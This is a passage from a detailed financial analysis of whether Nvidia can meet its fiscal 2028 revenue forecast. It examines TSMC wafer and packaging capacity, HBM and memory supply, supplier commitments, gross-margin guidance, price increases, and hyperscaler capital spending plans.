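The same method can be used to estimate how many 3-nanometer wafers are needed. About 65 dies of the largest size fit on one wafer. If 40 of them work, a wafer yields enough for 20 GPUs. At that rate, 6.2 million GPUs need about 310,000 wafers, or 26,000 a month. This excludes the wafers for Vera CPUs and networking chips.

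If a research firm estimates that Nvidia will get well over 65,000 packaged wafers a month, packaging is unlikely to cause Nvidia to miss its forecast. Nvidia would need better yields or more revenue per GPU than in this example if the estimate is below about 43,000. The estimate has to cover the period from about November 2026 to October 2027, when most of the GPUs sold in fiscal 2028 will go through packaging.

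It also matters whether the estimate is for a year's average or for capacity at the end of the year. Suppose total capacity rises steadily from 80,000 wafers a month to 120,000 over a year. The year's output is then about 1.2 million wafers, but multiplying the December figure by 12 would give 1.44 million. Nvidia gets only part of that output, because AMD and the companies that design custom AI chips need the same kind of packaging.

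### CPUs, networking and Groq racks

Kress also expects Nvidia's total CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028. Nvidia sells the Vera CPU both in NVL72 racks and on its own, and in November Kress added CoreWeave, Meta, Nscale and OpenAI to its list of buyers. She said demand for CPUs far exceeded supply.

The dollar effect is hard to calculate because Nvidia hasn't given a clear starting point. In August Kress put demand for all server CPUs at about $20 billion, and said the older Grace CPU had brought in more than $5 billion over the previous 12 months. If CPU revenue is $10 billion in fiscal 2027, doubling it adds $10 billion, or 3% of the $318 billion increase the forecast requires. If CPU revenue is $20 billion, the share is 6%. If the total includes CPUs inside NVL72 racks, some of the doubling will happen because Nvidia sells more racks.

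Supply could limit even the Vera CPU's modest contribution. Vera avoids the worst shortage because it doesn't use high-bandwidth memory, but it still needs TSMC wafers and substrates. In October, Futurum Research pointed to a substrate shortage at Intel, the largest maker of server CPUs. That shortage may lead some buyers to choose Vera, but it may also make substrates harder for Nvidia to get.

Networking is a bigger business and follows rack sales closely. It brought in $8.2 billion in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, up 162% from a year earlier, according to Alpha Spread. In the second quarter of fiscal 2027 it grew 18% from the previous quarter, the same rate as data center revenue as a whole. Sales of Spectrum-X, Nvidia's Ethernet line, were 2.6 times their year-earlier level. Nvidia has also begun volume production of switches with co-packaged optics, which convert electrical signals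 to light beside the switch chip. These switches save power but add another difficult packaging step to the supply chain, and customers can't make full use of new racks until the switches that connect them arrive.

Groq 3 LPX racks will matter least in fiscal 2028. Their output costs more per unit, so they suit only services that can charge extra for speed. Kress said in August that the racks were in full production and would ship in volume later that quarter, first to Nebius.

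Adding these products to a forecast based on $40 billion per gigawatt would count them twice, because Kress's figure already includes the CPUs, the networking and the Groq chips. The main exception is stand-alone Vera CPUs in ordinary servers.

### How Blackwell's slow start appeared in the accounts

Blackwell's problems began with the chip. In August 2024 Nvidia disclosed that it had changed a mask, one of the stencils for printing the GPU, to improve yields. It also took charges for Blackwell material with low yields. News reports then described problems with the racks, including overheating, leaking coolant and faulty connections between chips. Huang said this August that building the first generation had been "very challenging" because Nvidia had to rework the supply chain, the systems and the software together.

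Most of this was not visible in total revenue. Nvidia's sales rose in every quarter of fiscal 2025, from $26.0 billion in the first to $39.3 billion in the fourth, because customers kept buying Hopper while they waited. Quarterly growth slowed from 17% in the third quarter to 12% in each of the next two. It then fell to 6%, in large part because of export limits on sales to China.

Gross margin was a clearer signal. It fell from 78.4% in the first quarter of fiscal 2025 to 73.0% in the fourth, as low yields and more complex systems raised costs. Analysts expected a lasting decline. According to S&P Global, their consensus was that data center gross margin would be 74.0% in fiscal 2026, down from 78% in each of the previous two years, and would recover only partly, to 76.4%, in fiscal 2027.

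Vera Rubin has begun better on this measure. Nvidia forecast a third-quarter gross margin of 74%, plus or minus half a point, and reported 74.8%. Serious yield problems would probably have lowered the margin, even though Vera Rubin made up less than a fifth of data center revenue. But strong Blackwell sales raised the margin, because Nvidia makes Blackwell on production lines that have had two years to improve.

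The margin will be harder to interpret from now on. Nvidia expects it to fall to between 71% and 72% in the fourth quarter because of memory costs, so a production problem that also lowered it could go unnoticed. One percentage point of margin on $130 billion of revenue is $1.3 billion. If the margin comes in below 71%, it will matter whether Nvidia paid more for parts or wrote down faulty ones.

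### Signs to watch

Inventory was $32 billion at the end of July, up from $19.8 billion nine months earlier, and Kress said Nvidia had built it up for the Vera Rubin launch. The July figure was slightly more than the $29 billion cost of third-quarter sales. If Nvidia keeps the same proportion and expects about $142 billion of revenue in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, inventory of about $43 billion at the end of January would be normal. Much higher inventory together with weak guidance would mean that something is delaying systems.

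The Form 10-Q can help show where systems are held up, because it divides inventory into raw materials, work in process and finished goods. A jump in raw materials suggests that Nvidia is waiting for one scarce part while others pile up. Work in process rises when packaging, assembly or testing is slow, and finished goods rise when customers can't take delivery. The filing, which Oreskovic reported is late, is therefore worth reading as soon as it appears.

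On the path above, Vera Rubin accounts for about 25% of data center revenue in the current quarter and about 50% by the quarter that ends in July 2027. A lower share isn't necessarily bad if Blackwell makes up the difference, as it did in the third quarter. But by the second half of fiscal 2028, Blackwell probably won't be able to.

TSMC publishes its monthly sales by the 10th of the following month. The total includes chips for phones and PCs as well as competitors' AI chips, and TSMC reports it in New Taiwan dollars, so a single month proves little about Nvidia. Three-month totals are better. TSMC gets paid for a chip before Nvidia sells the rack containing it, so strong sales from now until next autumn would support the forecast, and flat sales in the spring would be an early warning.

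Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron also publish monthly sales, which track rack shipments more closely. However, some assemblers buy the GPUs and resell them inside the rack, while others charge only for assembly. A switch between the two arrangements can change revenue by billions of dollars without changing the number of racks. The assemblers' quarterly inventories are a useful check because unfinished racks show up there first.

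The January figures from all four companies are due by February 10, before Nvidia normally reports its fourth quarter. Lunar New Year falls on February 6 in 2027 and will close many factories for about a week, so a drop in February sales would be normal.

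## How to check memory supply, memory costs and price increases

Strong monthly sales at TSMC and the rack assemblers won't be enough for Nvidia to meet its forecast if memory runs short. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the memory in Nvidia's data center systems. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would keep rising in 2027.

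A memory shortage limits how many systems Nvidia can sell, which lowers its revenue forecast. But higher memory costs have led Nvidia to raise its prices, which increases the forecast even if it sells no more systems.

### The memory in a Vera Rubin rack

An AI model consists of billions of learned numbers, which a GPU has to read from memory repeatedly as it produces an answer. Ordinary memory is too slow for this, so the GPU uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of each other and mounted beside the processor. Each Rubin GPU has eight stacks of HBM4, the newest generation, with a total capacity of 288 gigabytes. TSMC can't finish the GPU if any stack is missing.

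The Vera CPUs use ordinary low-power memory, the type phones use. Each CPU can have up to 1.5 terabytes, so the 36 CPUs in an NVL72 rack can have up to 54 terabytes. The rack's 72 GPUs have nearly 21 terabytes of HBM. A Blackwell Ultra rack has about the same amount of HBM but only about a third as much ordinary memory, so the supply and price of ordinary memory matter much more for Vera Rubin.

If Vera Rubin made up all data center sales in fiscal 2028, Nvidia would need roughly 6.2 million GPUs in 86,000 racks, as estimated earlier. Those racks would hold about 50 million HBM stacks, totaling 1.8 billion gigabytes, and up to 4.6 billion gigabytes of ordinary memory. That much ordinary memory could supply almost 390 million phones with 12 gigabytes each. HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so the two types would use similar numbers of wafers.

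Memory makers can therefore give Nvidia only limited help by switching production lines from ordinary memory to HBM, because the switch makes ordinary memory scarcer and every Vera Rubin rack needs both. The shortage already affects Nvidia's smaller business outside data centers. Nvidia said in August that high memory and system prices had slowed sales of consumer PCs.

### Why output rises slowly

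Memory makers face the same limits as TSMC. A new plant takes two years or more to build and equip, and an existing line produces less while they convert it to a newer process.

For HBM, the maker also drills tiny vertical connections through each die, thins the dies, stacks them and tests the result. If each of 12 layers attaches correctly 99% of the time, only 89% of the stacks work. Nvidia must approve each maker's product before using it in volume. The bottom layer of an HBM4 stack is a logic chip, which SK hynix buys from TSMC, so some of the memory supply also depends on that overstretched chipmaker.

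Memory for the last systems sold in fiscal 2028 has to start production by about June 2027, a month before the GPU wafers, because HBM needs several weeks of stacking and testing before TSMC can package it.

Most of the large new plants will open too late to supply memory for fiscal 2028. In late 2025, Micron planned to produce the first wafers at its new Idaho plant in mid-2027, and Samsung planned to start its next big plant at Pyeongtaek in 2028. SK hynix expected its M15X plant in Cheongju to begin adding output in 2026. Unless Micron and Samsung have sped up a lot since then, nearly all the extra memory for fiscal 2028 has to come from M15X and from buildings that were already in use.

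### Reading the memory makers' results

郑 (2026), in *业绩超预期、首次提前一年给营收指引，英伟达盘后涨超4%*, cited memory as an example of the supply limits that Nvidia disclosed in August. Yicai, the Chinese business news outlet that published the article, had reported a month earlier that SK hynix's second-quarter operating profit rose 557%. Investors had expected more, and the company's American shares fell 9%.

An increase of 557% means profit was more than six times as high as a year earlier. Memory output can't grow nearly that fast, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices and a shift toward higher-value products. That supports what Kress said about costs but doesn't show that Nvidia will get more memory. Growth in bits shipped is more useful for checking supply because it measures the amount of memory regardless of price.

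Worldwide output of DRAM, the type of memory in both HBM and the CPUs' modules, usually grows roughly 20% a year. Nvidia needs its own supply to grow much faster, so it has to get memory that would otherwise go to makers of phones, PCs and other servers. A memory maker that forecasts 20% growth in bits for 2027 could still meet Nvidia's needs if it gives Nvidia a larger share of its output.

A memory maker being "sold out" doesn't necessarily mean that Nvidia is short of memory. SK hynix said in October 2025 that customers had booked its entire 2026 output, but Nvidia was one of those customers, and its revenue doubled. If a maker has sold all its 2027 output, that helps buyers with contracts and hurts those without.

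Micron normally reports in the second half of December, and SK hynix and Samsung in late January. The most useful things to look for in their reports are forecasts of bit growth, opening dates for new cleanrooms and any trouble with HBM4 yields. A three-month delay would matter for fiscal 2028 if the plant was due to open in early 2027, but not if it was due in 2028.

### From $119 billion to $390 billion of supply commitments

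Nvidia has responded to the shortage by promising large sums to its suppliers. Its supply commitments, which are agreed purchases of components and manufacturing capacity that suppliers haven't yet delivered, more than tripled in six months.

| Date (2026) | Supply commitments | Increase | Months of direct costs if the forecast comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 26 | $119 billion | | 11 |
| July 26 | $279 billion | $160 billion | 18 |
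| October 25 | $390 billion | $111 billion | 22 |

The last column compares the commitments with what Nvidia would spend on making its products, assuming sales follow the 18% quarterly growth path in fiscal 2028 and stay level after that. The period the commitments cover has doubled, even though Nvidia's sales are growing so fast that a larger total could have covered a shorter period.

Nvidia said the July increase was "primarily related to the procurement of memory". If "primarily" means more than half, Nvidia signed at least $80 billion of new memory contracts in three months. EconoTimes gives the October total but doesn't explain the latest increase. New contracts exceeded the $111 billion increase, because goods that suppliers delivered during the quarter dropped out of the total. Nvidia's cost of sales was about $29 billion, so if deliveries were similar, it signed around $140 billion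 of new commitments.

Shilov reported a larger figure, $540 billion, for Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers combined. Some of those commitments aren't for buying components, so the $390 billion figure is the right one for checking supply.

In July, Nvidia expected to pay the $279 billion on this schedule:

| Fiscal year | Supply commitments |
|---|---|
| 2027 (last six months) | $92 billion |
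| 2028 | $87 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion |
| 2030 | $6 billion |
| 2031 | $5 billion |
| 2032 and later | $1 billion |

Only $12 billion of the money in the July schedule was due after fiscal 2029, which ends in January 2029. Kerravala reported that Kress said in November that supply agreements ran to the end of the decade. Either Nvidia has signed much longer contracts since July, or the later years of the agreements contain few fixed purchases.

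EconoTimes didn't break down the October total by year. The late Form 10-Q should give that breakdown, and its fiscal 2028 figure is the one to compare with July's $87 billion.

### Do the commitments cover the forecast?

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the products. At a margin of 72.5%, the middle of Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2028, direct costs are 27.5% of revenue:

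$741 billion × 0.275 = $204 billion

The $87 billion in the July schedule covers only 43% of that, yet Kress based her confidence in the August forecast on these commitments.

Timing explains part of the gap. Nvidia expected to buy $92 billion of supply in the second half of fiscal 2027, but its cost of sales for those six months should be only about $66 billion. The other $26 billion would go into inventory and be available for fiscal 2028. Inventory was $31.6 billion in July, so it could reach about $57 billion by the end of January, above the $43 billion that would keep pace with sales. A figure that high might just mean Nvidia had stocked up on memory.

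Direct costs also include services such as assembly and freight, which Nvidia doesn't have to order a year ahead. It can order many parts a few months before it needs them. Long contracts make the most sense for scarce parts, which is why memory dominates the July increase.

The October total gives much better coverage if enough of the new contracts are for delivery by January 2028. Nvidia's direct costs from late October 2026 to January 2028 would be about $241 billion if it meets its forecasts. The following table assumes that suppliers delivered half of the $92 billion in the third quarter, so Nvidia would have signed $157 billion of new contracts.

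| Share of new contracts due by January 2028 | Total due by then | Share of direct costs covered | Left over if weekly sales stay flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $133 billion | 55% | nothing |
| Half | $212 billion | 88% | $42 billion |
| All | $290 billion | 120% | $120 billion |

All of these outcomes are possible, but the one in the first row is unlikely because Kress attributed the higher forecast to additional supply. If the Form 10-Q has a fiscal 2028 figure of $150 billion or more, Nvidia has contracts for most of what it needs. If the figure is still around $87 billion, the new contracts are mostly for later years and do little to support this forecast.

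Even full coverage in dollars wouldn't prove that Nvidia can deliver the systems. A commitment obliges Nvidia to pay, but a supplier's new production line may still not work on time. Commitments are also measured in dollars, so if memory prices double, the commitment for the same number of stacks doubles too. The rapid price increases Kress described must explain some of the growth in commitments from $119 billion to $390 billion, but Nvidia doesn't publish the quantities needed to work out how much.

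Nvidia also needs its parts in matching quantities. Even with enough HBM for 7 million GPUs, it can use only as much as it needs for the GPUs that TSMC can make and package. A large inventory may likewise contain too much of one part and too little of another. The commitments are good evidence that Nvidia has secured a place in the queue for memory, which is probably the hardest part to get at short notice, but weaker evidence that it can ship $741 billion of finished products.

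### What Nvidia would lose if demand fell

The last column of the table above assumes that weekly sales stay at the level Nvidia expects this winter, which would bring in $483 billion in fiscal 2028. Nvidia would then need about $71 billion less in parts and production than under its forecast. If half of the new contracts fell due by January 2028, it would have $42 billion of goods it couldn't use in fiscal 2028.

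How much of that Nvidia would lose depends on the contracts. Memory makers might agree to deliver later, and Nvidia could use some of the parts in fiscal 2029, although in July it already had $88 billion of purchases scheduled for that year. It could try to resell ordinary memory, but Kress told analysts that the AI buildout was causing much of the scarcity, so a fall in AI demand would probably lower memory prices just when Nvidia wanted to sell. HBM4 would be harder to resell because few companies besides AI chip makers can use it.

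This happened to Nvidia on a small scale in 2025, when the United States restricted exports of its H20 chip to China and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed. Its gross margin was 66.6% in the first half of fiscal 2026 and 75.0% in the first half of fiscal 2027.

If Nvidia had to write off half of the $42 billion, the charge would be $21 billion, almost five times as large. That would be painful but affordable, since sales of $483 billion at a 72.5% margin would still leave $350 billion of gross profit. Both numbers would be worse in a real slump, because sales could fall instead of staying flat and more of the $390 billion would become surplus.

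Nvidia records a charge on a purchase contract only once it expects not to need the goods, not when it signs. The notes in the Form 10-Q list provisions for excess inventory and purchase obligations. A sudden increase in these would be a sign that Nvidia had come to expect less demand, even if its executives were telling investors otherwise.

### The gross margin forecast

Outsiders can also measure the memory problem by Nvidia's margin forecast. In August, Kress told analysts that she was "resetting expectations" because of memory costs. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* called this the only blemish on the results.

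| Period | August forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter, fiscal 2027 | | 75.0% (actual) |
| Third quarter, fiscal 2027 | 73.5% to 74.5% | 74.9% (actual) |
| Fourth quarter, fiscal 2027 | 71% to 72% | 71% to 72% |
| Fiscal 2028 | 72% to 73% | 72% to 73% |

The third-quarter margin excludes some acquisition-related costs. Under standard accounting rules, it was 74.8%. According to 东方财富网, a favorable mix of products lifted the margin above the forecast, so the result doesn't mean memory became cheaper.

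According to 东方财富网's summary of the November call, Kress again said that the margin would bottom out in the fourth quarter and recover to 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028. So Nvidia raised its revenue forecast without changing its margin forecast. If costs had risen far above the August plan, it would have had to lower that forecast or raise prices further.

If Nvidia's gross margin fell from 75% to 71.5%, its direct costs would rise from 25% to 28.5% of revenue, an increase of 14% per dollar of sales. On fourth-quarter revenue of $130 billion, the difference would be about $4.6 billion.

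Memory prices must have risen a lot if they caused the whole 14% increase in direct costs. If memory previously made up 30% of those costs, its cost would have to rise by 47%. If it made up half, a 28% rise would be enough. These figures are only rough illustrations because Nvidia doesn't publish memory's share, and some of the increase comes from the early production of Vera Rubin and the additional ordinary memory in each rack.

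A further rise in memory prices would hurt profit more than revenue. If memory accounts for 40% of the $204 billion in direct costs, another 10% increase in its price would add about $8 billion to costs and lower the margin by 1.1 percentage points. Revenue would stay the same if Nvidia absorbed the cost and rise if it passed the cost on. A disappointing margin next year would therefore be a poor reason, on its own, to doubt the 75%.

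### How much of the 75% is price?

Nvidia expects the margin to recover in fiscal 2028 because higher prices take effect in the first quarter, which starts in February 2027. Kress called the price increases "executed", which suggests Nvidia has already put them through, but she gave no percentage.

In August, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein estimated that the new forecast added about $200 billion to Nvidia's earlier outlook of $1 trillion over three years. He asked how much of that came from each product and said he assumed part of it was pricing. Huang talked about demand outside the hyperscalers and the rise in revenue per gigawatt, but didn't say how much of the growth would come from higher prices.

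The effect is easy to calculate for any assumed increase. Divide 1.75 by one plus the price rise, and the result is growth at the old prices. These examples are illustrations, not estimates from Nvidia, and they assume that the increase applies to everything it sells for the whole year:

| Price increase | Growth at old prices | Fiscal 2028 revenue at old prices | Revenue from higher prices |
|---|---|---|---|
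| None | 75% | $741 billion | none |
| 5% | 67% | $706 billion | $35 billion |
| 10% | 59% | $674 billion | $67 billion |

A 10% price increase would provide about a fifth of the $318 billion in revenue that Nvidia has to add in fiscal 2028. Suppliers would then have to support growth of 59%, which is still very large but much easier than 75%.

The table counts a switch from Blackwell to the more expensive Vera Rubin as volume, so growth at old prices isn't the same as growth in the number of chips. Kress's figure of $40 billion per gigawatt for Vera Rubin may already include the price increases, so adding them to an estimate based on that figure could count them twice.

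The margin forecast helps to narrow the range. In the fourth quarter, direct costs should be 28.5% of revenue. To bring them down to 27.5% with no change in the cost of each system, Nvidia would have to raise prices by:

28.5 ÷ 27.5 − 1 = 3.6%

But Kress expects memory to become more expensive. If the direct cost of each system rose another 5%, Nvidia would have to raise prices by about 9% to reach the same margin, and if it rose 10%, by 14%. Better yields on Vera Rubin would lower other costs and so reduce the increase needed. A price increase between 4% and 9% seems a reasonable guess, which would put growth at old prices between roughly 61% and 68%.

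Higher prices may also have contributed to the November forecast increase. Going from 70% to 75% growth takes only 2.9% more revenue on the same base, so a small price rise could account for all of it. Shilov reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. But if Nvidia had raised prices by 2.9% while costs stayed at the August level, its margin would have improved from 72.5% to about 73.3%. Kress instead repeated the old margin range and attributed the extra growth to additional supply. Either that growth comes mostly from volume, as she suggested, or costs and prices have both risen since August.

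Customers can probably afford higher prices. Kress said in November that companies were renewing some multi-year rentals of Hopper GPUs at up to twice the original price, and that rental prices for the B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, had risen more than 60% since its launch. Owners of Nvidia's hardware are therefore earning more from it, which leaves room for a price increase of 5% or 10%. Makers of competing AI chips also need HBM and face the same costs.

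Kress left open the possibility that Nvidia would change prices in response to competition. She said that all customers pay the same prices and that Nvidia allocates scarce systems according to whether a customer has its site and money ready. Nvidia could presumably charge more if it sold to the highest bidder. That gives it some room to raise prices if memory costs rise again, though customers' budgets may not cover the increase.

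Higher prices will lift revenue in the first quarter of fiscal 2028 above what supply alone would support. On the 18% growth path, revenue rises from $120.7 billion, the 13-week figure for the fourth quarter, to about $142 billion. Nvidia would need only 12% more volume to reach that with a 5% price increase, and about 7% more with a 10% increase. A price increase lifts quarterly growth only once, so from the second quarter on, Nvidia would need 18% more volume every quarter unless it raised prices again.

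Nvidia should issue its margin guidance for that first quarter with its fourth-quarter results early in 2027, and this will be the first test of the price increases. A forecast of 72% to 73% would mean that the increases are keeping up with memory costs. If Nvidia again forecasts 71% or 72%, memory has probably become more expensive than it planned for. Its customers will then be paying more for each system while Nvidia keeps a smaller share of the price.

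## How to check customers' spending plans and data center readiness

Higher prices help Nvidia only if its customers can pay them and have finished data centers to put the systems in. On Nvidia's August call, Kress said the five largest hyperscalers were expected to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027 on capital expenditure (capex), which covers long-lived assets such as data centers and the chips in them.

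The 2026 figure is based mostly on the companies' own guidance, while the 2027 figure is a projection. By the end of October, the four biggest spenders had described their 2027 plans without giving numbers.

### What the companies said in the autumn

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion between July and September, up 84% from a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. He also tracked how their guidance for calendar 2026 changed:

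| Company | Capex, July–September | 2026 guidance in January | In July | In October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
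| Total | $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

Amazon's quarterly spending more than doubled from a year earlier, and $51.1 billion of it was for AWS, its cloud division. The company expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and thinks AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion over the past year.

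Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects capex to "increase significantly" in 2027. It also disclosed $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that haven't started. Those contracts are firmer evidence than the guidance, but they run over several years and include inventory and energy, so 2027 capex can't be calculated from them.

Microsoft was the only one of the four to lower its 2026 guidance, cutting it by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data center capacity. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, said demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion in the current quarter.

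Meta raised the bottom of its capex guidance range by $5 billion. The guidance includes principal payments on finance leases (Meta, 2026) but leaves out some of the construction done on Meta's behalf. Fitzgerald describes two projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, of which Meta will invest 20%. Meta will rent the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029, too late to matter much for Nvidia's fiscal 2028.

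Kress didn't name the five hyperscalers, but the fifth is presumably Oracle. Subtracting the other four companies' July guidance from her $800 billion total leaves $55 billion to $80 billion for Oracle. This is the least certain of the five figures, because it comes from subtraction and Oracle's financial year ends in May. Oracle usually reports its autumn quarter in mid-December, so it should be the first of the five to update its plans.

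The drop in Amazon's spending that these figures imply for the fourth quarter is probably an accounting difference, at least in part. The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so their guidance leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft all need to spend more than they did in the third quarter to reach their targets, which would leave only about $43 billion for Amazon, down from $78.7 billion. But Amazon's guidance is for cash capex, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figures for Amazon include finance leases.

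### How solid is $1.3 trillion?

Going from $800 billion to $1.3 trillion would be a one-year increase of about 63%. Kress gave no source for the projection, which most likely came from analysts' estimates. Fitzgerald thinks the big four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. If Oracle added $100 billion, which is a guess, the total would be $1.1 trillion, $200 billion less than Kress's figure.

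The companies normally give their first dollar guidance for the new year in late January and early February, a few weeks before Nvidia reports its fourth quarter. That first number tends to be low. Guidance for 2026 started at about $640 billion and has since risen 14%, to a midpoint of $730 billion. If guidance for 2027 rose by the same percentage, an opening total of about $1.05 trillion from the big four would reach $1.2 trillion by the autumn. With Oracle added, that would fit Kress's projection. An opening total below $900 billion would be hard to reconcile with her projection.

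It is less clear than it was a year ago whether the four companies can afford to raise capex from $730 billion to $1 trillion. Their combined free cash flow over the past 12 months was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The extra $270 billion is more than four times their free cash flow over the past 12 months. Some of it would come from growing cloud profits and the rest from borrowing.

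Shareholders have started to sell, partly over capex. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its results, its worst trading day ever, even though Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled. Amazon's fell roughly 7%. Both companies had also missed analysts' estimates for revenue and earnings. Microsoft beat the estimates, and its shares rose about 4%. A board may still trim next year's budget if its company's share price falls, especially for projects where construction hasn't started.

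The best argument for the higher figure is the cloud companies' backlog, the value of contracts that customers have signed but the companies haven't yet fulfilled. In 东方财富网's translation of the November call, the backlog is $2.5 trillion, up from $2 trillion three months earlier. To collect that money, the cloud companies have to build the capacity. But the contracts last several years, and some customers are AI labs that still have to raise the money to pay.

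### The share of capex Nvidia needs

Data centers bring in 93% of Nvidia's revenue. If that share holds, the forecast implies data center sales of about $689 billion in fiscal 2028. (The earlier quarterly path has $703 billion because it assumes slower growth in edge computing, but the difference hardly affects what follows.) Kress expects hyperscalers to account for roughly half, or about $345 billion, which is 27% of $1.3 trillion.

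We can compare this with the current year, fiscal 2027, in which hyperscale revenue was about $43 billion in the first quarter, $49 billion in the second and $60 billion in the third. If hyperscalers keep their third-quarter share of 56% in the fourth, they will add about $68 billion, for a total of $220 billion. Nvidia's share of the $800 billion in capex for 2026 would then be just under 28%.

| | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028, hyperscale at 50% | Fiscal 2028, hyperscale at 56% |
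|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale revenue | $220 billion | $345 billion | $386 billion |
| Growth | | 57% | 75% |
| Share of top-five capex | 28% | 27% | 30% |
| ACIE revenue | $173 billion | $345 billion | $303 billion |
| Growth | | 99% | 75% |

If the hyperscalers' budgets grow as projected, Nvidia doesn't need a larger share of them. The more demanding part of Kress's split is that sales to all other customers would have to double for hyperscalers to fall to half of data center revenue. Huang told analysts in August that these sales were growing 100% a year, so the assumption is consistent with the pace Nvidia reports, but the increase in dollars would be very large.

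The next table shows what happens if capex falls short, assuming that Nvidia keeps its current share of capex (27.5% before rounding) and that all its other revenue matches the forecast.

| Top-five capex in 2027 | Share Nvidia needs for $345 billion | Hyperscale revenue at current share | Nvidia's total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 billion (no increase) | 43% | $220 billion | 46% |
| $1.0 trillion | 34% | $275 billion | 59% |
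| $1.1 trillion | 31% | $303 billion | 65% |
| $1.2 trillion | 29% | $330 billion | 72% |
| $1.3 trillion | 27% | $358 billion | 78% |

The $200 billion difference between Kress's projection and the $1.1 trillion based on Fitzgerald's guess therefore amounts to about 13 percentage points of Nvidia's growth. At the lower figure, Nvidia could still grow 75% by selling more to other customers or by taking 31% of hyperscaler capex. The shortage makes it easier to sell more to other customers, since buyers want more systems than Nvidia can supply. Vera Rubin might help Nvidia reach the 31% share. Huang put the total cost of a gigawatt of data center at $60 billion, and with Vera Rubin, $40 billion of that goes to Nvidia.

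Much capex also goes to things Nvidia doesn't sell. Alphabet said about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers. If the same split applied to all five companies, they would spend about $845 billion on equipment in 2027, and Nvidia would need 41% of it. On the same assumption, its share this year is about 42%.

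### Why capex and Nvidia's categories don't match

A share of 27% is useful for comparing one year with the next, but it isn't the fraction of hyperscaler spending that goes to Nvidia. Amazon's capex, for example, includes warehouses and delivery equipment. Hyperscalers also buy many of their systems from assemblers, so their capex includes the assemblers' work and profit, and the purchase may be recorded months after Nvidia's sale.

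The larger problem is that hyperscalers also rent capacity from neoclouds. Nvidia counts its GPU sales for that capacity under ACIE, but Microsoft may count a long rental as capex. Microsoft's explanation for the $5 billion cut suggests it does this for at least some third-party capacity, because late deliveries would not otherwise have changed the total. If so, those GPUs are in Microsoft's capex but not in Nvidia's hyperscale revenue, and the true share is higher than 27%.

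Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business*, concluded from the August split that Nvidia's fortunes are "increasingly spread" beyond four or five capex budgets. That is true if customers are counted by name, but part of ACIE is indirect demand from hyperscalers. In November, Kress said that AI labs building their own data centers had also contributed to ACIE's growth.

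Ordinary companies are still a small part of ACIE. Carmakers and their suppliers bought $8 billion of Nvidia systems for their own premises in the 12 months to July, and financial services, manufacturing and health care together bought $7 billion. ACIE brought in $40 billion in the last quarter of that period alone. If hyperscalers and AI labs cut back at the same time, enterprise demand of that size couldn't replace the lost revenue.

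Despite these mismatches, the two series have moved together recently. The big four's capex rose 22% from the second calendar quarter to the third, and Nvidia's hyperscale revenue rose 23% in its own third quarter, which runs a month later. If the companies report higher capex in January and Nvidia's hyperscale revenue doesn't rise by a similar amount, that would suggest more of the money was going to buildings or other companies' chips.

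### Amazon's 2 million GPUs

The most specific customer plan Nvidia has disclosed is AWS's deployment of another 2 million GPUs, which runs until July 2028 and also includes Vera CPUs.

AWS should receive about half of the GPUs in fiscal 2028. If it receives the same number each quarter, the share is half, because four of the plan's eight quarters are in fiscal 2028. Deliveries will probably start slowly, since Nvidia sold only about 176,000 Vera Rubin GPUs to all customers in the third quarter, according to the earlier estimate. But if deliveries grow in line with Vera Rubin sales and then level off, the share in fiscal 2028 is still 48%.

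One million GPUs would bring Nvidia $91 billion to $113 billion, at the $91,000 and $113,000 per GPU used in the packaging estimate. That is 26% to 33% of the $345 billion it needs from hyperscalers. The lower end is more likely because Amazon designs much of its own networking equipment, and some of the GPUs may be Blackwell. The GPUs would need about 2.8 gigawatts of power, based on Nvidia's figures for the Ohio site.

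A plan of this size makes the hyperscale half of the forecast more believable, particularly because Amazon designs competing chips. But Nvidia, the seller, announced the deployment schedule, and Kress didn't say whether Amazon has to pay if it takes fewer GPUs than planned, or what happens if its data centers are late.

### Customers' own chips

All of the big cloud companies also design their own AI chips, usually with help from companies such as Broadcom. Google's are called TPUs, and Amazon's main line is Trainium. A custom chip does fewer things than a GPU, but the cloud company gets it at close to cost instead of paying Nvidia's margin of more than 70%. That saving is more attractive now that free cash flow is negative at three of the four biggest spenders.

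Nvidia's customers outside the cloud business are also designing their own chips. In August, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked Huang why Nvidia was investing in OpenAI and Anthropic when both were doing so. OpenAI had just presented a chip called Jalapeño and claimed it was better than Blackwell in some respects.

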